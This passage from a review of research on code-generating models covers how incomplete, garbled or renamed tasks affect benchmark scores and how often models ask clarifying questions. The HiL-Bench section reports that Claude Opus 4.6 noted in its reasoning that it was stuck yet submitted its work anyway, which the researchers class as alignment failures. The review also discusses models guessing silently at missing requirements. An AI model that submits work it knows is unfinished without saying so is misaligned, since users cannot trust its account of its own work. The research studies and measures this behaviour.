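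The share of Claude Sonnet 4's programs that ran without an error fell from 98.2% to 97.6%, a difference of one program, so missing names are unlikely to explain why it solved 12 fewer tasks. For GPT-5-mini the share fell from 97.6% to 91.5%, a difference of ten programs. Missing names could have caused some of those errors, although GPT-5-mini solved only three fewer tasks in total after the renaming.

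### When deleting a constraint led to the right algorithm

The most surprising results are the gains. In one LiveCodeBench problem, roads connect cities so that exactly one route links any two. The program must find the shortest journey that visits every city, starting and ending anywhere.

A traveller who returns to the start has to use every road twice. Leaving out the return saves the distance between the last city and the first, so the best journey starts and ends at the two cities that are farthest apart. The official solution to AtCoder's *Tree and Hamilton Path 2* therefore subtracts the distance between those two cities from twice the total length of the roads. To find them, a program starts at any city, finds the city farthest from it, and then finds the city farthest from that one.

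With the original description, the model subtracted only the longest single road. Suppose a central city has roads of length 2, 3 and 4 to three others. The roads total 9 and the longest route is 3 + 4 = 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. The model's program gives 2 × 9 − 4 = 14. The sample in the prompt has the same figures, so the program failed a case for which the prompt included the correct answer.

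The edit deleted the line saying that road lengths lie between 1 and 10⁹. The model then wrote the two searches and got 11. Akli and colleagues think that the bound, together with the words "Beware overflow" in a sample, led the model to use the longest road instead of the longest route. It is hard to see why, since both programs add up the same large numbers and Python's integers don't overflow. Akli and colleagues also say that the wrong formula gives the right answer when all roads meet in one city, but it fails in the example above, where all roads do meet in one city.

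Akli and colleagues examined two sets of gains by hand. For the 54 LiveCodeBench tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after losing a requirement, they found these causes:

- In 21 tasks, the algorithm had been right all along, but the program read its input in the wrong format. They think that the constraint line had suggested the format of a different contest website.
- In 19, the constraint had suggested the wrong algorithm, as in the road problem.
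- In 9, it had pushed the model towards a faster method with a bug in it.
- In one, it had triggered a remembered but unsuitable template.
- In 4, they found no link.

The other set was the 52 tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved only when the description was vaguer. Akli and colleagues attribute 14 of these successes to renamed variables that no longer triggered a memorized solution, and another 14 to general terms such as "network" in place of "graph". In one case, "countries" exchanging "currency" became "entities" exchanging a "resource". The model had processed the exchanges from last to first, which prevented gains from carrying forward, but after the change it processed them from first to last. They suggest that a model associates currency with conversions in reverse.

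### Whether selection exaggerates the gains

Explanations like these are easy to produce after the fact, because a reader who knows that the second program passed can nearly always connect some difference in the prompts' wording to some difference in the programs' steps. Akli and colleagues attributed only 3 of the 52 gains and 4 of the 54 to chance or an unknown cause.

The surface-noise figures suggest that the true share is much higher. Across the ten models, there were 294 gains on LiveCodeBench when a requirement was deleted and 296 when typos and damaged punctuation were added. Since typos don't remove misleading constraints but produced about as many gains, most of the gains after deletion probably come from borderline tasks, where any edit might change the result. Vaguer wording produced 411 gains, so it may have an effect of its own, but it also produced more losses.

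Akli and colleagues tried to guard against chance by looking for tasks on which at least two models improved. They found 69 when the wording was vaguer and 27 when a requirement was missing. But if each model's gains had fallen on LiveCodeBench tasks at random, about 58 and 31 tasks would have met this criterion. Results are more likely to change on moderately difficult tasks than on very easy or very hard ones, which would raise the expected numbers further.

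The selection also inflates the size of the effect. On the 69 tasks, gains outnumbered losses by 154 to 50, but the researchers had chosen these tasks because each had at least two gains. They then called 47 tasks from the two groups "clean" because no model got worse on them, and concluded that the original descriptions of these tasks mislead models. Choosing the tasks with the most losses instead would make the same edits look harmful.

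Akli and colleagues did check how thorough the tests were and found that they ran 91% of the lines in the newly passing programs, so most of those programs are probably correct. But the researchers call the study exploratory and say that the gains could be coincidental. A gain would be much better evidence that a constraint had misled the model if the model had nearly always failed that task in repeated runs of the original prompt.

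### Heavier rewriting and contradictions

Much larger losses appear in Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*. They had GPT-4 write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each task in HumanEval and MBPP. Five researchers reviewed the results and corrected those that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended defect. Seven models then wrote programs, and the original tests decided whether they passed. These are the average changes in points:

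| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | −22 | −18 |
| Ambiguous | −27 | −17 |
| Contradictory | −61 | −25 |

The paper's summary gives the losses as 20–40 points, which understates the effect of contradictions on HumanEval. GPT-4 fell from 73.8% to 6.7% there.

One task is to compute the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version leaves out "triangular", and the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. That is sensible for prisms in general, but the function doesn't accept the measurements the tests supply. The ambiguous version calls the prism a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the model computed the area of a triangle and ignored the stretching. This looks more like a real misreading, because the phrase does describe a solid. The contradictory version asks for both a computed result and a formula in words, and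 the model returned both and failed.

The tests accept only solutions to the original task, so when a description contradicts itself, the score depends on which of the conflicting statements the model follows. A model that follows the inserted statement fails, as would a person. The 61 points therefore measure how rarely the models happened to follow the original requirement, and are weak evidence of how well they program. The incomplete descriptions have the same problem to a lesser degree.

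The drop in scores depends on how much an edit removes. Four models of the same families and sizes appear in both this study and the one by Akli and colleagues. On HumanEval, they lost an average of 20 points with Larbi and colleagues' incomplete descriptions and 11 when Akli and colleagues removed a single requirement. A reported drop therefore means little unless the study also says what was missing from the descriptions.

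Richter and Papadakis ran both sets of altered descriptions on three newer models. They used a version of MBPP with 378 tasks and more thorough tests, and only the 182 LiveCodeBench problems published after the models' training data ended. The changes in Pass@1 were as follows:

| Altered descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | −35.7 | −39.4 | −37.5 |
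| MBPP, incomplete | −40.6 | −43.1 | −43.8 |
| MBPP, contradictory | −66.8 | −64.6 | −65.4 |
| HumanEval, under-specified | −5.0 | −12.7 | −6.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, under-specified | −2.3 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

The first three rows use the descriptions from Larbi and colleagues, and the last two use those from Akli and colleagues. Richter and Papadakis suggest that the worked examples in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench partly made up for the missing information. The heavier rewriting of the MBPP tasks probably also accounts for part of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly as much as the smaller models on the rewritten MBPP tasks, as one would expect if the descriptions no longer contained the necessary information.

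Ordinary benchmark descriptions can have the same defect. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the tests require the largest whole number. In Akli and colleagues' companion paper, three researchers reviewed 33 unaltered MBPP descriptions that a trained classifier had flagged and agreed that 24 lacked a requirement. Some failures under "original" descriptions therefore also happen because the model guessed a missing requirement incorrectly.

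When a task description is unclear, a model often writes programs that all behave the same way, so a user who compares several of them may see no sign that the description allows another reading. Richter and Papadakis had each model write ten programs per task, with some randomness. On 50–73% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved identically on the benchmark's test inputs. On 23–55%, all ten behaved identically and were wrong, compared with roughly 10% under the original descriptions.

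## Disguised goals: recognising, guessing or asking

When a model writes ten programs for an incomplete description and all ten behave the same way, it may have recognised a task from its training data or made the same guess ten times. Recognition gives the right program only if the user wanted the familiar version of the task. A guess gives a program that rests on an unstated assumption. The model could instead have asked the user what the description meant, which takes some of the user's time but can supply the missing fact.

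### Problems that people cannot read

Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, damaged problems until people could no longer understand them and then asked five models to solve them. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers added typing errors, deleted words or cut the text off partway, each at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. They used three sets of 20 problems:

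- old problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers
- LeetCode problems published in March 2025, after the release of all five models
- problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions released in 2021.

When the problem text was damaged at strength 0.3, the models lost 5% of their original score on the old LeetCode problems and 49% on the new ones. Above 0.7, they solved the old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and the new ones in none of 900. Four researchers looked at samples of the damaged text, and none thought they could understand a coding problem damaged beyond 0.5. The comparison with the models is rough because the researchers only reported what they believed they could understand.

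The new problems were also harder. Without any damage, the models solved about 61% of the old ones and 33% of the new ones. But difficulty alone is a poor explanation for why the models solved none of the new problems above strength 0.7. If the scores on both sets had fallen in the same proportion, about 65 attempts at the new problems would have succeeded. A bigger weakness is that the 900 attempts cover only 20 problems, and a few famous ones may account for most of the 122 successes.

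One problem was truncated to "Given a signed 32-bit integ". All five models still wrote a correct program for LeetCode's "Reverse Integer", which reverses the digits of a number, although the sentence could just as well have ended with a request to count the digits. Sendyka and colleagues call this behaviour "eager pattern matching", and it is hard to see how else the models could have got the right answer here.

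Some of the other successes look more like reasoning. DeepSeek V3 solved an equation in which `sqrt` had turned into `Xqrh`, `QqTt` and `s@rf`. The brackets and numbers were intact, so a patient reader could recover √(1 + √(2 + √x)) = ∛(1 + √x) and find that x is 49. Gemini 2.0 answered "even" to a question that broke off after "Is f(x) = 3^(x² − 3)", where "even or odd" is a natural way for the question to continue. The paper lists both among the problems that lack the information needed for legitimate reasoning. The evidence that models relied on memory is much stronger for LeetCode than for MATH, because only the LeetCode tests include new problems for comparison.

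A correct program written for an unreadable request suggests that the model may be unreliable, because it would probably have written the same program if the user had wanted something else. To test this, Sendyka and colleagues wrote a problem that asks for the separate medians, or middle values, of two lists. It resembles a famous problem that asks for the single median of two sorted lists combined. For the lists 1, 3, 5 and 2, 6, 10, the separate medians are 3 and 6, while the combined median is 4. All five models wrote a program for the famous problem. This was clearly an error, because the text was readable and lacked only a required running time.

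Another of their problems asks which of two sorted lists, joined end to end, is longer. All five models solved the readable version. When the researchers garbled it, three mistook it for the median problem and the other two wrote something unrelated.

Nobody could expect a correct program from that text. A good programmer would have said that it was unreadable, but in the main experiment, a model that said so or asked what the text meant would have scored no better than one that guessed wrong. Models had to give code or a final answer. If a model gave neither, the request was repeated up to three times, after which the attempt counted as a failure.

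### Similar tasks with different answers

Much older models made the same kind of mistake. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) reports that Codex failed 17 of 20 slightly altered problems from another practice site, often by solving the original problem instead. For instance, when asked for the product of a set's elements, Codex returned their sum.

Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson made this kind of comparison systematic in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. They wrote 60 templates with blanks for numbers or text. One describes a function that adds up the even integers in a list between two positions, inclusive. Filling in 1 and 8 gives one task, and filling in 2 and 8 gives another that needs a different program, so a model can't pass both with one remembered program. The 100 tasks made from each template form a question neighbourhood.

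Honarvar and colleagues tested 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at two temperature settings. The total of 1,320,000 programs works out at five attempts per task and setting. They calculated three scores for each neighbourhood. Suppose it had only four tasks, and a model passed them 5, 5, 3 and 0 times out of five:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13 of 20 programs | 65% |
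| Solved at least once | 3 of 4 tasks | 75% |
| Solved every time | 2 of 4 tasks | 50% |

The model can solve the task with three passes, but not reliably. The task with no passes may be one where it has trouble with particular numbers.

All 22 models had notable weaknesses, and they solved many neighbourhoods only partly. Setting the temperature to zero made some models more consistent but had little effect on accuracy. Honarvar and colleagues argue that tasks in one neighbourhood should be equally difficult, so solving only some of them points to a gap in reasoning or training data. This is mostly reasonable, but some numbers create special cases. For example, the elements "from index 0 to index 1, both exclusive" form an empty list, and a human programmer might get that wrong too.

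When a model solves only some of the tasks in a neighbourhood, the result also doesn't show what it did on the others. Before concluding that it solved a similar, familiar task instead, a researcher has to check whether the wrong program would be correct for that task, as Codex's sum was. The new templates have no famous originals to check against, because Honarvar and colleagues wrote them from scratch to keep memorised solutions out of the test.

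Zhang and colleagues changed one piece of logic in existing tasks and compared models' accuracy on the changed tasks with their accuracy on the originals. As a control, they also tested versions with only the descriptions reworded. On BigCodeBench, a set of relatively difficult Python tasks, models lost an average of 46% of their original accuracy when the logic changed and 5% when only the wording did, so unfamiliar wording explains little of the loss. But the Llama models' programs for the changed tasks scored only 0.21 to 0.24 for similarity to the old solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the failures were probably not near-copies.

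### Goals given only by examples

A user may describe a goal entirely through examples. Suppose the request is for a function that turns `ABC` into `ABCBA` and `XY` into `XYX`. Both of these functions do that:

```python
def mirror(s):
    return s + s[:-1][::-1]

def complete(s):
    for i in range(len(s)):
        if s[i:] == s[i:][::-1]:
            return s + s[:i][::-1]
```

`mirror` adds all but the last character of the text in reverse order, while `complete` adds as few characters as it can to make the text a palindrome. Given `ABA`, `mirror` returns `ABABA`, and `complete` returns `ABA` because it is already a palindrome. Neither the request nor the results of running both functions on the given examples show which one the user wants. A third example with the expected output for `ABA` would settle this question.

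*CONTRA* (2026) describes an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, that finds such questions automatically. It has a model write several programs, runs them on the same inputs and generates questions from any differences in their outputs. This would work here if the model wrote both functions and the inputs included something like `ABA`. It would not help if every program contained the same guess, as often happened in Richter and Papadakis's experiment.

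The `complete` function solves a real contest problem that Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *ClarifyCodeBench* to illustrate a missing example. After they deleted the sample that turns `ABC` into `ABCBA`, a model wrote a program that returns `ABCCBA`. This was an ordinary mistake, because the description still asked for a "shortest palindrome" and `ABCBA` is shorter. Fang, Li and colleagues instead blame the missing sample and say that the model should have asked.

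Examples can supply what the prose leaves out, as LiveCodeBench's samples do. Wu and Fard (2024), in *HumanEvalComm*, rewrote HumanEval descriptions to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. One original task is to add 1 to every number in a list. Their ambiguous version says "incremented by a number", but the examples still turn 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 4, so the number must be 1. In a version meant to be both ambiguous and inconsistent, the examples turn 1, 2, 3 into 3, 4, 5. That prompt is a coherent request to add 2, and a model that follows it fails the original tests. To stop the examples from settling the question, Wu and Fard often wrote a wrong alternative into the prose.

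### What students leave out of their prompts

Students often know what a program should do but can't get a model to write it. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens because students lack the technical vocabulary or because they leave out information the model needs. The researchers used 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a function's signature and a few tests, and described the function in English. A version of Codex then wrote the function from the signature and the description, without seeing the tests. If it failed, the student could try again.

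Lucchetti and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary by replacing technical terms in 953 of the prompts with alternatives that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer". They generated 200 programs per prompt with GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Some replacements lowered the success rate, but correcting students' non-standard terms rarely raised it.

To test the effect of missing information, the researchers listed the facts that a good description of each task contains and followed 290 series of students' attempts. Prompts that lacked one of these facts almost always failed. In one task, the function receives a shopping list and a tax rate and returns the total bill. Six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 come to 14.43, and 7% tax brings that to 15.4401. The test expects 15.44. One student described the whole calculation but didn't mention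 rounding, and the program failed. After the student added a sentence about two decimal places, the next program passed. Another student reworded the description several times without mentioning rounding, and gave up.

The vocabulary experiment is the more rigorous of the two because the researchers changed only the words. They chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, so some of the link between clues and success is built in. Even so, the rounding example is convincing, and Akli and colleagues' HumanEval results support the same conclusion, since deleting a requirement did more harm than making the wording vaguer.

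The students could see the expected result of 15.44, but the model could not. A user who has examples can include them in the prompt.

### Silent guessing

Most benchmarks give a model that correctly guesses a missing requirement the same score as one that asks about it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that this rewards silent guessing, which is hard to notice because the program usually runs.

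A clarifying question is worthwhile when guessing would waste more of the user's time, on average, than the question takes. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to the reading that a loan due today is not overdue, and a wrong guess would later waste an hour of the user's time. Guessing would waste 12 minutes on average, so a two-minute question is worthwhile. If a wrong guess would waste only five minutes, the average falls to one minute, and it's better for the model to choose the likelier reading and tell the user which one it chose.

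Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents can tell when to ask. They took database queries and software issues and created three to five gaps in each by removing or obscuring information or adding contradictions. The agents could question a simulated person who knew the missing facts. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask. It also shows the percentage of gaps that each model's questions resolved.

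| Model | Queries: all information | Queries: had to ask | Queries: gaps resolved | Issues: all information | Issues: had to ask | Issues: gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

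The drops are so large partly because of how the researchers chose and scored the tasks. They kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and they count a task as solved only if the agent resolves every gap. An agent that independently had a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 13% of the time. Missing a gap probably matters less in most real requests, so the share of gaps resolved is the better measure of how well these models ask.

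The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Gemini asked broad or badly aimed questions about the database queries. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the problem but carried on. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted its work.

### How often models ask

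In Wu and Fard's experiment, the prompt let models either write code or ask questions, and more than 60% of the responses to defective descriptions were code. Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Fang and colleagues tested newer ones on 419 contest problems, each with one to three missing details, and instructed them to ask whenever a requirement was ambiguous. The problems called for an average of 1.65 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, GPT-5 asked 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were not about the missing details. When two details were missing, even the best model asked about both in only 8% of the problems.

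Step-by-step reasoning didn't help. With it switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly less often, 0.24 questions per problem.

Fang and colleagues also report that scores were 8 to 20 points lower on the ambiguous problems than on complete ones, even though the models could ask questions. That comparison is doubtful because the two sets of scores probably come from different problems. All the scores for complete problems correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 80, and *CONTRA* mentions that the benchmark includes 80 fully specified tasks.

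In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked on under-specified office tasks in 100 sessions, with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Asking more often helps only if agents ask when information is missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents either a full issue from SWE-bench Verified or a vague summary of it. A neutral prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows, in percent, how often agents failed to ask about a vague summary ("missed") and how often they asked about a full issue ("needless").

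| Model | Neutral: missed | Neutral: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures under the stronger prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it's a strong programmer, so being good at coding evidently doesn't make a model ask questions. Training can change this. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that a model trained further on defective descriptions asked questions in 64% of its responses while remaining competitive at writing code.

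### How much the answers help

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about the vague summaries, every model resolved more issues than it did without answers, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, but Llama 3.1 reached only 54%. The better questions were about the intended behaviour. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked about four questions per issue, while Qwen 3 Coder immediately asked six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, which a real user often wouldn't.

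The newest models ask useful questions when told to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. For two cheaper models, Li and colleagues also measured what the answers were worth:

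| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered between half and two-thirds of the score lost to missing requirements. Scores without questions were so low partly because the requests could leave out how the tests would run the software and what output they required, which no model could be expected to guess. The instructions also told every agent to clarify such details, so the results don't show how often these models would ask on their own.

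The agents in SWE-Clar had to ask all their questions before they started building, which works better for some gaps in a request than for others. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. But Trinh and colleagues found that many gaps become visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions about a database task but couldn't look at the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

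## Coding agents in repositories with unfamiliar names

Unlike a model that answers once from its prompt, a coding agent can look up unfamiliar names and correct wrong ones. If the purpose of `send_invoice` is unclear, the agent can open the file that defines the function. If it writes a name that doesn't exist, the program stops with an error, and the agent can correct the name and run the tests again.

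A coding agent first has to find the right code. A repository, which holds all of a project's files, is often far too large to read for one task. Agents mostly search it for words, so what they read depends on the names programmers chose.

### Searching by name

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* that commercial agents such as Claude Code and most research agents now use a method called "grep-first retrieval". The command `grep` prints every line that contains a given piece of text. The agent takes a word from the bug report, searches the repository for it, reads the code around the matches, guesses the cause and searches again with a better word.

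Suppose a user reports that the overdue count includes loans due today. A coding agent that searches for `overdue` will find `count_overdue`. If the function is called `func0`, the search misses it, and the agent has to search for `loan` or `date`, or open files one by one. If an unrelated function happens to be called `overdue_total`, the agent will probably read that first.

Text search works well on ordinary code. Lin and colleagues compared two agents on 274 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's Codex, which searches text, included every function that needed changing in its first five guesses for 83.2% of the issues. LocAgent, which follows a map of which functions call which, did so for 59.5%. Codex often failed in ways that a map could have prevented, such as stopping at a call without reaching the function being called. But in Lin and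 colleagues' pilot with 20 tasks, an agent given an optional tool for looking up calls still mostly used `grep`.

Text search has an advantage on these benchmarks because bug reports tend to contain names used in the code. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, found that more than half of the issues in SWE-bench Lite mention the file, class or function that needs the fix. They also wrote queries without any such names, such as a request for all functions with more than 15 parameters except constructors. None of the four existing search tools they tested ever returned exactly the right set of functions. Those tools ran on older models, though, and a current agent could write a short script to count parameters.

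A name in the bug report can even make searching the repository unnecessary. In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, Bellam (2026) asked open models to list the functions that needed changing in 300 issues newer than the models. Qwen3-4B's first ten guesses included all of these functions for 18.7% of the issues when it could search the repository, and for 17.7% when it saw only the issue. Searching helped the larger Qwen3-32B more, raising its score from 20.7% to 32.8%.

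Bellam's result complicates a common argument that models have memorised benchmark fixes. Models that see only the text of a SWE-bench Verified issue can often tell which files need changing. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) reports that the researchers who found this partly attributed it to possible memorisation. Some of this success must come from memory, since many of the projects are famous. But models also identified the right files for issues they could not have seen, so a correct guess about a file is weak evidence that a model remembers the fix.

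Agents can also search by meaning, using the kind of model that Face/Off tested on code search. On 500 older issues, adding this search raised Qwen3-4B's score by 10.4 points and Qwen3-32B's by 3.2. Names still affect this kind of search, however. In Face/Off, misleading names cut the models' scores by about half or more.

### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a project

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested what happens when a famous project stops looking familiar. Their framework, SchrodingerRepo, takes the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and shows the agent a changed version of each repository that behaves as before. It has four levels, which can run separately or together:

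- Level 1 rewrites the issue. One model paraphrases and reorders the text and drops inessential details, sometimes including names. A second model checks that no requirement has gone missing.
- Level 2 renames the project's own files, folders, classes, functions and module-level variables.
- Level 3 changes the order of definitions within a file.
- Level 4 rewrites the code near the bug in a different form, with the bug still in it.

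For Level 2, the framework collects the project's own names, excluding Python's built-in names and those from outside libraries. It splits each name into words and replaces each word with a plausible alternative. `QuerySet`, a class in the web framework Django, might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` would then become `Ledger` in other names too. Capitals and underscores stay in place.

The files on disk keep their original names throughout Level 2. A translator between the agent and the repository makes the new names appear real:

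1. The agent sends a command that uses the new names, such as a search for `LedgerSuite`.
2. The translator changes this to `QuerySet` and runs the command on the original files.
3. It puts the new names into the output before the agent sees it. It does the same for the issue text and error messages.
4. When the agent has finished, the framework compares the final files with the original ones. The difference is the agent's patch, which the benchmark's ordinary tests then check.

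The real tests can therefore run unchanged, and a correct patch doesn't fail just because a test calls a function by its old name. The names in the issue text also still match those in the code, so if the issue mentions a class, the agent can search for it under its new name.

Levels 3 and 4 do change the files. For Level 3, the framework finds which definitions must come before others, such as a class that another class extends, and picks a random order within those limits. Chen and colleagues kept a reordered or rewritten repository only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests that reveal the bug still failed.

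To save computing time, Levels 3 and 4 cover only the files that the official fix touches, whereas Level 2 covers the whole project. A smaller effect from Levels 3 and 4 is therefore weak evidence that order and coding style affect agents less than names do.

### Lower scores and longer searches

All the models used mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold that lets a model run commands, with a limit of 250 actions per issue. The table shows Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, in percent.

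| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Level 1: issue text | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Level 2: names and paths | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Level 3: order | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Level 4: code near the bug | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four levels | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell 14.4 points with all levels on, from 56.7% to 42.3%. The other three lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points, but Chen and colleagues ran Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only on the 300 issues that showed the strongest signs of memorisation.

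Renaming caused the largest single drop for each of the three models in the table. It accounted for all of DeepSeek's loss and most of GPT-5.1's. For GPT-5.4-mini, the other levels added nearly five points to the loss.

Chen and colleagues say they averaged three runs with different new names. However, every score in the table equals a whole number of issues out of 500. That would be unlikely if the scores were averages of three runs, so they may come from single runs. A loss of six points is 30 issues, too many to attribute to chance. DeepSeek's loss at Level 3 is four issues and could easily be due to chance.

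These are also not the strongest agents of late 2026, and GPT-5.1's starting score is oddly low. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a score of 65% for the older GPT-5 in *RepoMirage*, using the same scaffold and benchmark. Chen and colleagues used default settings. With more reasoning, GPT-5.1 might well have started with a higher score, and its score might perhaps have fallen less.

The agents' effort changed much more than their scores. This table shows the average number of actions per issue and the average number of input tokens, in thousands.

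| Change | GPT-5.1: actions | GPT-5.1: tokens | GPT-5.4-mini: actions | GPT-5.4-mini: tokens | DeepSeek: actions | DeepSeek: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 178 | 11.3 | 66 | 46.2 | 1,047 |
| Level 1 | 20.3 | 177 | 11.6 | 67 | 61.5 | 1,495 |
| Level 2 | 33.5 | 468 | 14.9 | 137 | 98.1 | 3,332 |
| Level 3 | 21.8 | 204 | 13.3 | 107 | 47.5 | 1,099 |
| Level 4 | 21.7 | 204 | 12.7 | 92 | 48.9 | 1,227 |
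| All four levels | 33.1 | 466 | 19.8 | 234 | 99.8 | 3,702 |

Renaming alone more than doubled the number of tokens each model read. Tokens rise faster than actions because an agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so each extra action lengthens the input for all later ones. With all levels on, DeepSeek read about 5.5 million tokens per solved issue, compared with 1.4 million in the original repositories.

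Exploration made up 83.6% of DeepSeek's extra actions and 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's, and the rest were editing and testing. Chen and colleagues define exploration as moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running small pieces of code to see what they do. DeepSeek's most common extra action was running small pieces of code, while GPT-5.4-mini hardly did this and mainly read and searched more. These shares would be more informative alongside the same figures for the original runs, because an agent that always uses four-fifths of its actions to explore would show this pattern whenever its runs got longer.

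Chen and colleagues suggest that agents that explore more cope better with unfamiliar names, since DeepSeek took the most actions and lost the fewest points. Gemini is a counterexample, although it was tested on a different set of issues. It took about as many actions as DeepSeek, rising from 51 to 92, but lost the most points.

### One bug, found twice

One Django issue illustrates the longer search. Django creates a method called `get_FOO_display` for some fields, where `FOO` is the field's name, and it was overwriting methods that programmers had written with the same name. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the folder `django/db/models` and immediately found the right file. It opened the file, saw that Django created the method without checking for an existing one, and added the check. The run took 37 actions.

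In the disguised repository, the file was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries`, and the method's name followed the pattern `render_FOO_label`. The agent listed the folders, searched source files and tests for anything related to display, and eventually found the code. It then read the surrounding code, tests and configuration, and reproduced the bug in a small example to confirm that it had the right method. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions. The limit was 250, so a slightly longer search would have failed, and some of the lost points may come from agents that ran out of actions.

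The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, when an agent only has to answer questions about a repository. On 144 questions about three Python projects, disguising the code lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7 points, and renaming alone lowered it to 66.4. DeepSeek lost only half a point but took 43% more actions.

*RepoMirage* also made the search harder by renaming the file with the bug, putting a module under the old name that passed on the file's contents, and adding similar-looking decoy files. It also hid imports behind chains of other files and moved constants elsewhere. The average share of issues that eight models resolved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Because *RepoMirage* changed more than names, its result supports SchrodingerRepo's finding about effort better than its finding about names. In *Programmable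 Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), unused strings containing a word from the issue also misled an agent's search.

Poor names probably do much less harm in everyday projects. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built clean and messy versions of six repositories and ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times in each version. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. On clean code it used 7% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

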